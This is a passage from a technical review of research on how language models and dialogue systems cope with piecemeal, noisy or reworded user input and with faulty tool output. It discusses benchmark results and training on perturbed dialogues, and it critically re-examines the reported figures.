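Handa and Azad ran ten language models with seven retrieval methods and with no retrieval, five times per question, for a total of 1.5 million conversations. The average word-overlap F1 was 5.1 points (11.7 per cent) lower in SHARDED than in FULL when the search query contained all the user's turns so far, and 7.1 points (16.3 per cent) lower when it contained only the latest turn.

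The latest turn is often useless as a search query. In one conversation, a user wanted to know when a series in the *Real Housewives* television franchise started. In the third turn, the user said only that the series was from the largest city of the state, and the search returned pages about a Taiwanese temple and a Chinese film. The assistant had already answered incorrectly with the start date of the New York series. In the fourth turn, the user identified the state as Georgia by naming a radio station there, and the assistant gave the correct date for the Atlanta series.

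The assistant got full marks for that conversation because only its best answer counts towards the score. The simulated user also keeps supplying clues until the assistant is right or the clues run out. A real user might have believed the first date the assistant gave and left, so the published losses probably understate the harm to users.

The losses do not come from scoring answers by word overlap. When a language model judged the answers of three of the assistants for correctness instead, the average gap with the full history as the query was 3.8 points, compared with 4.1 in F1.

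### Rewording and spreading

CONCAT contains the same clues as SHARDED but delivers them together, so it splits the loss in two:

$$F_{\text{FULL}} - F_{\text{SHARDED}} = \underbrace{F_{\text{FULL}} - F_{\text{CONCAT}}}_{\text{rewording}} + \underbrace{F_{\text{CONCAT}} - F_{\text{SHARDED}}}_{\text{spreading over turns}}$$

The table gives these losses in F1 points, with all the user's turns in the search query. A negative number is a gain.

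| Retrieval method | FULL score | Lost to rewording | Lost to spreading | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense (embeddings) | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| RAPTOR (embeddings of passages and summaries) | 46.4 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 |
| HippoRAG2 (graph, searched by embeddings) | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG (graph, searched by names) | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
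| ToG-2 (graph, searched by names) | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| LightRAG (graph, searched by keywords) | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| No retrieval | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Across the seven retrieval methods, rewording the question lowered scores by 5.8 points on average, and spreading the clues over several turns raised them by 0.6. Most of the drop therefore came from the phrasing. BM25's Recall@5 fell from 45.6 to 18.6 per cent when the clues replaced the original question. Phrases such as "I'm trying to find out" probably hurt retrieval in the same way as the padding that Perçin and colleagues added to single questions. HippoRAG, ToG-2 and LightRAG first use a language model to pick out names or keywords, so the extra words affect them much less.

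Some of the loss from rewording may come from the assistants rather than the search. Without any retrieval, the ten models kept 89 per cent of their score on the reworded questions, but Llama 3.1 8B kept only 67 per cent. Either the small model struggled with lists of clues or the clues were harder to understand than the questions.

Spreading the clues across turns has two opposite effects. Each new turn triggers another search, which can find passages that the single search missed, but the assistant also has to combine information from different turns. To isolate the second effect, Handa and Azad selected 54,876 pairs of conversations in which both versions had found every needed passage. The average F1 was 73.7 for FULL and 62.1 for SHARDED. They conclude that the models failed to combine evidence they had already found.

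Their set-up may also explain part of this gap. On each turn, the assistant sees the conversation and the passages from the current search, but not those from earlier searches, so it can lose passages it has already found. With all the user's turns in the query, HippoRAG2 found 69.6 per cent of the needed passages over a whole conversation but 64.6 per cent in its last search. With only the latest turn in the query, the figures were 74.8 and 52.5 per cent. A system that kept its earlier search results might lose less.

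### Repeating the earlier clues

Handa and Azad tried two repairs on three of the models. RECAP adds a final turn that restates every clue, and SNOWBALL repeats all the earlier clues in each new turn. When only the latest turn was the search query, RECAP recovered 92 to 123 per cent of the loss for the three methods that search by names or keywords, and 7 to 39 per cent for the other four. SNOWBALL's results were similar, except that BM25 did worse with it than with no repair. A restated question helps only if it also works as a search query, and a list of clues is a poor query for BM25.

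Recoveries above 100 per cent mean that the repaired conversations scored higher than the original questions. This may be partly because RECAP gives the assistant an extra attempt and only the best attempt counts towards the score. RECAP also requires knowing which turn is the last, so SNOWBALL is more practical.

A third approach, Plan-on-Graph, has a language model plan each search in several steps. It lost only 2.0 points when given the whole history, but its score on the original questions was no better than BM25's. It also made about 22 language model calls per search on a complete question, compared with 2.5 for ToG-2.

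### A model's own earlier answers

In the sharded conversations, the assistant needs every turn to answer the question. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations in which the last question is complete on its own, so the earlier turns may help or distract but are not needed. The benchmark has 801 questions from medicine, finance and law, with reference answers averaging about 75 words. One to four related questions come before each of them. For example, a user asks how vehicle taxation has changed in the United Kingdom, then what the current rules are, and finally which two extra documents a driver needs in Northern Ireland.

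The user's questions follow a fixed script, so this user cannot react to the model's answers either. Each model answers every question, and its earlier answers stay in the conversation. A language model splits the final answer into single statements, and another checks them against the reference. Precision is the share of statements that the reference supports, recall is the share of the reference's facts that the answer covers, and factual F1 combines the two. The table compares results for the last question when it is asked alone and when it comes at the end of the conversation.

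| Model | Factual F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2 → 27.9 | 57.4 → 55.4 | 24.3 → 24.1 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0 → 28.1 | 41.9 → 42.6 | 32.2 → 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 → 19.5 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 21.0 → 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.3 → 20.3 | 43.5 → 44.3 | 22.9 → 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 → 18.7 | 33.3 → 35.3 | 20.6 → 19.1 |

Factual F1 fell for 12 of the 13 models, by about 7 per cent on average, and the fall was statistically significant for nine. Recall of the required facts rose for eight models, but precision fell for all 13 because their answers contained more statements that the reference did not support. Many of these statements may be true, as the reference lists only essential facts. Statements that contradicted the reference made up 3.85 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's answers when it was asked directly and 4.00 per cent after a conversation. Much of the measured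 drop in accuracy therefore comes from extra statements rather than contradictions.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to mistakes and irrelevant material in the models' own earlier answers. They do not estimate what share of the decline these cause, but they report several tests:

- They replaced Qwen2.5 7B's earlier answers to 100 finance questions with correct ones written by people. Its final answers became better than when it received the last question alone. The correct answers may also have contained facts that it could reuse.
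- They took 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well and inserted either irrelevant facts, irrelevant errors or relevant errors into the previous turn. The scores fell further with each kind, and relevant errors did the most damage.
- They compared the quality of earlier and final answers in ordinary conversations. The correlation in factual F1 was 0.36, which accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in the final answers.

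The effect is real, but the correlation suggests it is modest in ordinary conversations. When GPT-4o inherited Qwen2.5 7B's weaker answers, its factual score rose even though it made more claims that contradicted the reference, which complicates the explanation.

Retrieval had a much larger effect on scores than conversation did. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5 7B scored 19.9 on single questions and 17.7 after a conversation. When the system searched on every turn, the scores were 40.8 and 41.0. Retrieval therefore eliminated the decline, but the 0.2-point advantage for conversations is too small to support Chen and colleagues' claim that it reversed the decline. The test was easier than a live search because the system searched only the reference documents for the benchmark's own questions.

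The best search query also depends on how users talk. Here each question was complete, and searching with the current question scored 41.0, compared with 37.8 for searching with the whole history on every turn. In the piecemeal conversations, searching with the history was better for six of the seven methods, because a single clue rarely identified the topic.

### Users who are vague or contradict themselves

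Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, added noise to two benchmarks in which an agent serves a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up and change records. They drew five kinds of user noise from logs of real conversations. These are their variations on a passenger's question about how many suitcases their reservation allows:

- ambiguous: the passenger doesn't mention the reservation
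- inconsistent: the passenger thinks the limit is either one or three
- redundant: the passenger asks the same thing twice
- topic drift: the passenger also asks about meals and aisle seats
- boundary probing: the passenger asks whether one suitcase too many would be acceptable

Wang and colleagues used a language model to write the noise. They tuned its instructions to lower the score of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as much as they could while keeping the tasks solvable, so the noise should be harsher than what a typical customer produces. In the DuConv tests, ChatGPT only imitated human examples of noise.

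They also damaged the tools' responses, for example by returning an error or leaving out a field. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | τ²-Bench, clean | User noise | Tool noise | VitaBench, clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87 | 78 | 56 | 47 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 72 | 61 | 53 | 45 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73 | 65 | 57 | 51 | 41 | 41 |
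| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 | 50 | 44 | 46 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 63 | 61 | 40 | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47 | 37 | 31 | 25 | 20 | 17 |

Averaged over all 25 model settings, user noise lowered the completion rate on τ²-Bench from 64 to 56 per cent, and tool noise lowered it to 42 per cent. The tools' responses are the agent's supplied knowledge in these tasks, so the larger drop under tool noise suggests that the agents were relying on that knowledge. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a model can often work out what a badly worded request means but cannot guess what a failed tool would have returned. They add that the simulated user may be hard to control, so some of the intended noise may not reach the agent.

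They describe contradictions as the most damaging user noise and ambiguity as fairly mild, but in their retail tasks every model scored lower with ambiguous users than with inconsistent ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 73.2 per cent to 55.2 with ambiguous users and to 59.1 with inconsistent ones.

### Scores that rise under noise

On VitaBench's delivery tasks, many models did as well or better with noisy users than with clean ones. Wang and colleagues published two clean scores for these tasks, one next to the user-noise results and one next to the tool-noise results, and the two often differ.

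| Model | Clean, user-noise results | Clean, tool-noise results | Ambiguous | Topic drift | Inconsistent | Redundant | Boundary probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.0 | 53.7 | 39.4 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0 | 62.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 47.0 | 49.3 | 48.0 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 54.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-Max, without reasoning | 27.0 | 47.5 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
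| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 33.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 49.0 |

Measured against the first clean score, GPT-5.2 did as well or better under four of the five kinds of noise. Measured against the second, it lost between 8 and 14 points under all five. All of a model's drops are calculated from the same clean score, so one unusual clean run can make the model look robust or fragile to every kind of noise.

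Some of the gains may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues ran a quarter of the tasks four times each, and most of the delivery scores are whole percentages, which is consistent with 25 tasks and 100 runs. At a success rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 5 points for each score ($\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$) and about 7 points for the difference between two scores. The gains of 5 to 7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 are within one standard error of the difference. The 17-point gain for o3 with redundant users is larger, but it shrinks to 2 points when measured against the other clean score.

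Noise can also help an agent. A customer who repeats a request may make it clearer, and a vague customer may prompt the agent to ask for details it would otherwise have guessed. Separating these effects from chance would require repeated runs without noise.

On the airline tasks, each of the 16 models scored the same with boundary-probing users as with clean ones, to one decimal place. Separate runs would almost never produce that, so the boundary-probing column probably repeats the clean scores.

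A model can become less reliable even when its average score barely changes. In the piecemeal conversations, Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 F1 points, the least of the ten models. Handa and Azad also measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores across the five runs of each question. For Gemma, that gap grew from 7.6 to 15.0 points, because its best runs improved while its worst runs got worse. Across all the models with retrieval, it grew from 13.4 to 19.7 points. Handa and Azad conclude that conversations make systems less reliable, but some of the added variation comes from the simulated user, which worded the same clue in 11 different ways in 15 conversations.

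Results vary between attempts at the same task even when researchers control the user more tightly. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), simulated bank customers follow rules written for each task, such as mentioning that a lost card has turned up once the agent has frozen all three cards. The agent has to find the bank's policies in about 700 documents. The best system completed 25.5 per cent of tasks in a single attempt, but no system completed more than 13.4 per cent in all four of its attempts. The best system therefore completed some tasks in one attempt and failed them in another.

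If a model completes a task half the time, whether or not the user is noisy, there is a one-in-four chance that it succeeds with the clean user and fails with the noisy one, and the same chance of the reverse.

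## Training on perturbed dialogues

Researchers can also add perturbed dialogues to the training data, which helps explain why a model's score dropped when only its test input was perturbed. If the score recovers, the perturbed text still contained most of the information the reply needed, and the earlier drop came from unfamiliar wording rather than lost information. If the score recovers only on the type of noise used in training, the model has learned to handle that noise but has not become more robust in general.

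Two other outcomes can look like robustness. Extra training may have improved the model on all inputs, including clean ones. Or the model may have learned to ignore part of the conversation, which helps when an edit preserves the meaning but causes over-stability when an edit changes it. A full experiment would therefore test each model on its own training noise, other kinds of noise, clean input, and edits that call for a different reply. Most dialogue studies run only some of these tests.

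### How EnCo trains

EnCo, which scored highest on DuConv under all eight kinds of perturbation, differs from BART+Know only in its training. For each training dialogue, Wang and colleagues made five positive samples, which should get the same reply as the original, and five negative samples, which differ from it in meaning.

A positive sample contains a paraphrase of the conversation that keeps the entity names. To train a paraphrasing model that preserves names, Wang and colleagues started from 22 million Chinese sentence pairs and kept the 6.5 million in which both sentences mentioned the same entities. They also removed a random share of the triples, between 0 and 15 per cent. A DuConv conversation has about 17 triples, so this removes roughly one on average.

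A negative sample changes the entities in the conversation. Each entity has a 30 per cent chance of being edited, and the type of edit is also random, which gives these overall probabilities:

| What happens to an entity | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Titanic | 70% |
| Replacement by an entity of the same type | Titanic becomes Alien | 24% |
| Replacement by an entity of another type | Titanic becomes James Cameron | 3% |
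| Deletion | Titanic becomes a blank marker | 3% |

Wang and colleagues made the same changes in the triples to keep the model from recognising negative samples from mismatches between the conversation and the graph alone.

With these probabilities, some negative samples are identical to the original. A conversation with one entity stays unchanged 70 per cent of the time, and one with five entities 17 per cent of the time ($0.7^5$). The paper mentions no step that discards such copies.

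### The losses

EnCo's training minimises the sum of two losses. The cross-entropy loss falls as the model gives the human reply $u_n$ a higher probability, both for the original dialogue and for each positive sample $(C^+, K^+)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} = -\log p(u_n \mid C, K) \;-\; \sum_{(C^+, K^+)} \log p(u_n \mid C^+, K^+)$$

The contrastive loss compares internal vectors. If $h$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the context encoder's outputs for the original conversation, a positive one and a negative one, then

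$$\mathcal{L}_{ctr} = -\sum_{C^+}\sum_{C^-} \log \frac{e^{h \cdot h^+}}{e^{h \cdot h^+} + e^{h \cdot h^-}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{ctr}$$

with $\alpha = 1$. If the original is as similar to the negative conversation as to the positive one, a pair contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the dot product is 2 for the positive and 0 for the negative, the contribution falls to 0.13. The loss therefore pushes the vectors for *Titanic* and *Alien* apart and pulls those for two phrasings of the *Titanic* question together.

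The context encoder reads only the conversation. A separate encoder handles the triples, and the model combines their outputs afterwards. As printed, the contrastive loss therefore does not involve the knowledge graph, and the cross-entropy loss uses only original and positive samples, so the edited graph of the negative samples, $K^-$, appears in neither. If the formulas are right, editing the triples had no effect on training, though the code that Wang and colleagues released may differ from them.

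Going by the formulas, EnCo never trained on wrong facts, only on dialogues with about one fact missing, so it could not have learned from examples how to recognise a false triple. Yet when the graph contained wrong entities, its performance dropped little more than half as much as BART+Know's. The smaller drop more likely comes from relying less on the graph, or from drawing more on the conversation.

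EnCo also does not learn how to reply when the meaning changes, because its negative samples have no target reply. The contrastive loss makes the encoder represent a question about *Alien* differently from one about *Titanic*, but nothing in the training rewards a different answer. The DuConv tests could not have revealed an improvement in such replies, because they score every reply against the original reference.

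### What the ablation separates

Wang and colleagues removed each addition in turn and measured BLEU-1 on clean test data. Their table's caption names DuConv, but the columns show results for the music and travel parts of KdConv.

| Training | KdConv, music | KdConv, travel |
|---|---|---|
| BART+Know | 34.21 | 39.45 |
| Positive samples as extra training data, no contrastive loss | 36.02 | 42.80 |
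| Contrastive loss, no extra training data | 36.59 | 43.29 |
| Both (EnCo) | 39.39 | 46.61 |

Each addition helps on its own, and the gains are roughly additive. On the travel conversations, the two additions gained 3.35 and 3.84 points separately and 7.16 together. The ablation does not show which addition makes EnCo more robust, because it includes no tests on noisy data. It also can't separate the effect of the paraphrases from that of the missing triples, since every positive sample contains both.

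Wang and colleagues also compared the paraphrases with two cruder edits, training on 1, 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the DuConv samples. One edit blanked out 70 per cent of the words in a conversation, and the other swapped pairs of words until about 30 per cent had moved. EnCo did better with paraphrases than with either edit at every training size. This supports training on paraphrases, but the experiment measures how well the model learns from few examples, not its robustness to noise.

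The noisy DuConv scores are slight evidence of transfer because EnCo's advantage extended beyond the paraphrases it had trained on. Testing every combination of training and test noise would also require models trained on each of the other kinds of noise.

### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

*DialAug* (Poddar, Wang and Reinspach, 2022) reports a grid of tests on models that choose a reply from a list instead of writing one. Its model uses BERT, an earlier language model, to turn the conversation and each candidate reply into vectors, then picks the reply whose vector has the highest dot product with the conversation's. During training, the model learned to choose the same reply for the original conversation and for a damaged copy. A contrastive loss also pulled together the vectors of the conversation, its copy and the right reply.

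The table shows how often the model ranked the right reply first among 51 candidates on Taskmaster, a set of conversations about cinema tickets.

| Noise in training | Clean | Early turns cut | Words deleted | Words reordered | Typos | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 84.6 |
| Early turns cut | 87.6 | 85.7 | 79.9 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| Words deleted | 88.5 | 76.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
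| Words reordered | 88.0 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| Random words inserted in place of others | 89.0 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 82.3 |

Poddar and colleagues conclude that a model handles the noise it trained on but does not generalise well to other kinds, citing training on deletion and testing on reordering as an example. This example does not hold on Taskmaster, where training on deleted words raised the score on reordered words by 9.5 points, three quarters of the 12.6 points gained by training on reordering itself. Training on cut turns fits their conclusion much better, as it raised the score by 9.2 points on cut conversations and by almost nothing elsewhere.

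Deletion and reordering both break up the sequence of words, so a model trained on either may learn to rely on individual words instead. That helps on both tests, but it would make the model more like the two-layer transformer that hardly responded to shuffled words. The grid contains no edits that change meaning, so it can't show whether the model also became over-stable.

Inserting random words into the training dialogues gave the best score in the table on clean data but the worst on all five noisy tests. Gains on clean data are therefore a poor guide to robustness, which is a reason for caution about the EnCo ablation.

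The grid also helps show whether a drop comes from unfamiliar input or from lost information. On Taskmaster, cutting the early turns lowered the ordinary model's score by 11.3 points, and training on cut conversations recovered 9.2 of them, so the remaining turns contained nearly everything the model needed. On the Ubuntu technical support chats, the same cut lowered accuracy from 82.8 to 69.0 per cent, and training recovered only 3.1 points. Most of that drop probably came from missing information, which training cannot restore.

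Poddar and colleagues' own method, ConMix, replaces 30 per cent of the words in a conversation with words from another conversation in the same training batch. They describe it as consistently robust to noise not seen in training. On the larger Ubuntu dataset, it raised accuracy by 1.3 points on typos, 1.6 on synonyms and 0.8 on clean input, so only about half of the gains on noisy input are improvements in robustness itself.

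### Simulated speech errors and real ones

Real noise is a harder test of transfer than a second kind of artificial noise. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained their Topical-Chat model on simulated speech recognition errors and tested it on both simulated errors and transcripts of real speech. The scores measure how well the model chose the right reply from five candidates on frequent topics.

| Training data | Simulated errors, WER 10% | Simulated errors, WER 30% | Real transcripts |
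|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 66.6% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Written text without punctuation | | | 66.4% |
| Simulated errors, WER 10% | 69.8% | | 66.9% |
| Simulated errors, WER 30% | | 64.2% | 66.1% |

Training on perturbed dialogues raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on simulated errors, but by only 0.1 to 1.6 points on real transcripts, depending on the error rate used in training. Real errors had lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 10.7 points. The real test set for frequent topics has only 40 dialogues of 20 or more turns each, so each score has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, and the smaller gains may be due to chance.

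Removing punctuation from the training text helped about as much as simulating transcription errors. On rare topics it gave the best result, 71.3 per cent against 69.4 for the ordinary model. This is probably because the model learned the noise that simulated and real transcripts share. All raw transcripts lack punctuation, but only about a tenth of the real word substitutions occurred in the simulated data.

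A model trained on simulated errors replied "that is a lot of money" to the garbled remark about $110 million, while the ordinary model asked about food. Across the whole test, however, people rated the two kinds of model about equally.

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *TOD-DA*, describe the training data of the system that won the DSTC10 challenge. They generated noise in several ways at once:

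- A speech synthesiser read the written conversations aloud in various accents, and a real recogniser transcribed the audio.
- A program added filler words, repetitions, false starts and corrections, such as "a cheaply, nope, moderately priced hotel".
- Another program swapped letters that sound alike and split words in two, so that "restaurant" became "restau rant".

They also adapted the training data to the change of city. For the knowledge task, they took earlier written conversations and replaced the places and knowledge snippets with ones from the DSTC10 collection. For dialogue state tracking, they produced about 377,000 dialogues by filling sentence templates with values from the new database.

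A single model trained on this data recorded the user's whole request correctly in 40.7 per cent of turns, compared with 0.4 per cent for the official baseline and 36.1 per cent for the runner-up team. On the knowledge task, a single model scored 74.3 for choosing the right snippet and a combination of several models scored 79.3, while the baselines scored below 50.

The result does not show that simulating speech caused the improvement, because Tian and colleagues report no version without the speech simulator and their 1.6-billion-parameter model was larger than the GPT-2 baseline. The earlier comparison of manual and automatic transcripts suggests that the new places may have mattered more, at least for state tracking, where recognition errors caused only a small part of the loss.

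### Teaching a model when to change its reply

All these methods reward a model for keeping its reply. Niu and Bansal also trained models to change it. For meaning-preserving edits, they continued the training of an existing model on pairs of an edited conversation and the original human reply. For negations and antonyms, the original reply is the wrong target, so they added a max-margin loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid s_i) + \sum_i \max\big(0,\; M + \log P(t_i \mid a_i) - \log P(t_i \mid s_i)\big)$$

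where $t_i$ is the reply, $s_i$ the original conversation, $a_i$ the edited one and $M = 0.1$. The second sum reaches zero once the reply is about 10.5 per cent more probable after the original conversation than after the edited one ($e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$).

Models that had finished ordinary training already gave the human replies a lower probability after the edit, as the loss required, so the loss had no effect. Niu and Bansal therefore used the model's own replies as targets. The drop in probability weakens their claim that the models ignored negation.

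The table gives VHRED's activity F1, the score for technical verbs such as "install". Before the extra training, VHRED scored 5.94 on clean conversations.

| Edit used in training | Edited test, before | Edited test, after | Clean test, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
| Common words dropped | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
| Words replaced from a paraphrase database | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
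| Paraphrase written by a neural model | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Grammar errors added | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 |
| All five of the above | | | 6.74 |
| Negation added | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Word replaced by its antonym | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

Training on the neural paraphrases brought the score on paraphrased conversations almost back to the original level on clean ones. Most of the earlier loss was therefore avoidable, and the paraphrases must have kept most of what the replies needed. But the same program generated the paraphrases for training and testing, so VHRED may have adapted to that program's style. Niu and Bansal tested each model only on clean input and on the kind of edit it was trained on, so they didn't measure whether training on one kind of edit helps with others.

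Part of the gain also seems to be general improvement. Training on swapped words raised VHRED's score on clean dialogues from 5.94 to 6.42, although swapped words had not hurt the model before this training. For the meaning-changing edits, Niu and Bansal checked whether the gains came from the max-margin loss alone. They trained with random conversations in place of edited ones, and this had no effect. They report no similar check for the meaning-preserving edits, such as an equal amount of extra training on clean dialogues.

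Human judges compared the original model's replies with those of each retrained model on 100 clean conversations. The model trained on all five meaning-preserving edits won 49 comparisons and lost 28, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The model trained on words from the paraphrase database won 37 and lost 41, despite its higher F1.

For negation and antonyms, training is meant to lower scores, since a model that responds to the new meaning should no longer match the old reply. But the score can also fall if the reply gets worse. In one example, a user advises someone to reinstall a program, and the edit adds "don't". Before the extra training, VHRED gave the same irrelevant reply to both versions. Afterwards it gave the negated version a different but still unsuitable reply, which contained "I don't know how to do that" twice in one sentence.

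Niu and Bansal did not apply this training to the friend-finding game, in which each bot has its own knowledge base. Training a bot to ignore misleading entities would also train it to ignore true ones, because it can't identify the shared friend's entities during play. Wrong facts in a knowledge graph cause the same problem. Unless the conversation or the model's parametric knowledge reveals the error, training can only make the model rely less on all of its facts.

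Some of VHRED's fragility came from its vocabulary rather than its training data. The original model treated "cake" and "cakes" as unrelated words. When Niu and Bansal split rare words into smaller pieces, grammar errors lowered the model's score by 0.13 points instead of 0.34, without any training on errors. Most current language models also split words into pieces, so they do not have this weakness in the same form.

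### Rewarding sensitivity to the conversation

Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, turned the usual method around. They damaged the conversation history in the ways that Sankar and colleagues had used to test sensitivity, and rewarded the model when the damage made a reply less probable. For a reply $Y$, an original history $X$ and a damaged history $X'$, the reward and penalty are

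$$R = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{P(Y \mid X')}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \min(0,\, R - M)$$

where $M$ is again a margin. A reply that is four times as probable with the original history earns a reward of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. "I don't know" is about equally probable with either history, so it earns almost nothing. The penalty lowers the probability of replies that the model would give to the damaged history just as readily.

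On DailyDialog, damaging the dialogue history raised perplexity by 3.69 points for the model trained on perturbed dialogues and by 2.71 points for the ordinary model. Rewording that preserved the meaning raised it by 0.77 and 0.75 points respectively, so the training made the model more sensitive to damage but not noticeably more sensitive to harmless rewording. The evidence is less firm than these averages suggest, because the 3.69-point rise had a standard deviation of 1.65 across five runs. The test also used the same kinds of damage as the training, so the model may have learned to recognise scrambled text.

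Training on perturbed dialogues also improved human ratings. Twenty graduate students chatted with each model, and their average rating for consistency with the conversation was 3.05 out of 5 for the model trained this way and 2.69 for the ordinary model. In a separate comparison, training without perturbations to whole utterances lowered the consistency rating from 3.02 to 2.71, about the level of the ordinary model. Training without any perturbations to individual words lowered it less, to 2.84.

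This approach conflicts with some of the earlier ones. Poddar and colleagues trained a model to choose the same reply after words were shuffled, while Zhou and colleagues penalised a model for giving the same reply. Both methods apply one rule to every shuffled sentence, but neither rule is right in every case because shuffling leaves some sentences clear and reverses the meaning of others.

### Removing shortcuts from the training data

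Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering*, tested whether models rely on surface wording. They trained SimpleTOD on the MultiWOZ conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants, once with the full text and once with only frequent phrases such as "I need to". Entity F1, which measures whether the system names the right database entries, was 35.8 with the full text and 34.3 with only the frequent phrases. A recurrent model's score fell by only 1.1 points.

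The ten most common entities account for about 64 per cent of all entity mentions in the systems' replies, so a model can predict answers from frequent phrases. Yang and colleagues reduced the model's reliance on these patterns in two ways.

In contrastive pre-training, a BERT model learned to produce similar vectors for a sentence, such as "I need to find a moderately priced hotel", with and without its shortcut phrase. The best version removed the three-word phrases that most affected which entities appeared in the reply. For adversarial filtering, Yang and colleagues trained 100 simple classifiers, each on a random 30 per cent of the examples, and used each one to predict the rest. They discarded every example that at least 75 per cent of its predictions got right, then repeated the process on the remaining examples. The table shows entity F1.

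| Training | Clean | Words paraphrased | Words deleted | Sentences paraphrased | Sentences inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.74 | 11.33 | 12.67 | 15.01 | 16.47 |
| Contrastive pre-training | 31.50 | 29.15 | 28.13 | 28.95 | 23.96 |
| Filtering | 31.35 | 27.22 | 26.51 | 26.04 | 21.30 |
| Both | 30.98 | 29.89 | 29.28 | 29.20 | 28.69 |

Filtering more than doubled the score on paraphrased words without changing the text of the training conversations. The model therefore cannot have learned what paraphrases or deletions look like, so its earlier sharp drop in score must have come largely from shortcuts in the training data. Among the training experiments on dialogue, this is the clearest evidence that such a drop can reflect a model's reliance on surface wording.

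Training on perturbed dialogues lowered the score on clean input, where the shortcuts still work, by nearly 6 points. The model may also have learned to ignore useful information. Yang and colleagues list "I don't care" among the phrases with little meaning, but a user who says this when asked about a price range has answered the question. The study also did not test edits that change the meaning, so a model that now ignores common phrases might miss an important one.

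### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Most recent training experiments concern tasks other than dialogue. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on about 123,000 instructions. They varied the share of perturbed instructions from 0% to 100%, dividing the changes equally among dropping common words, shuffling words, deleting words, replacing words, inserting words and adding typos. Most of these edits affected a quarter of the words, and some removed part of the meaning.

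On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the smaller models achieved these scores when every test instruction was perturbed:

| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| Clean instructions | 50.6 | 56.5 |
| Half of the instructions perturbed | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| All instructions perturbed | 53.8 | 56.8 |

Alajrami and colleagues conclude that noisy instructions can make language models more resilient. For Qwen, however, training with noise only restored the performance lost in ordinary fine-tuning, and for Llama the difference was 0.3 points or less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, training on noise raised the two models' scores on perturbed instructions by at most half a point. Models trained on huge amounts of untidy web text may have little left to gain from a few thousand artificial typos.

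*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) fine-tunes a separate model on each kind of perturbation, which is the right design for measuring transfer. But it tests each model only on clean input and on perturbations of the same level, and it does not test models trained on mixed noise on single kinds of perturbation.

The training method can matter more than the perturbed data itself. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares several ways of training on the same contrastive examples, in which a model has to pick out the correct context. The paper's own training objective improved the models, while ordinary fine-tuning on the examples, or mixing them into reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct choice, either gave no useful signal or made training collapse.
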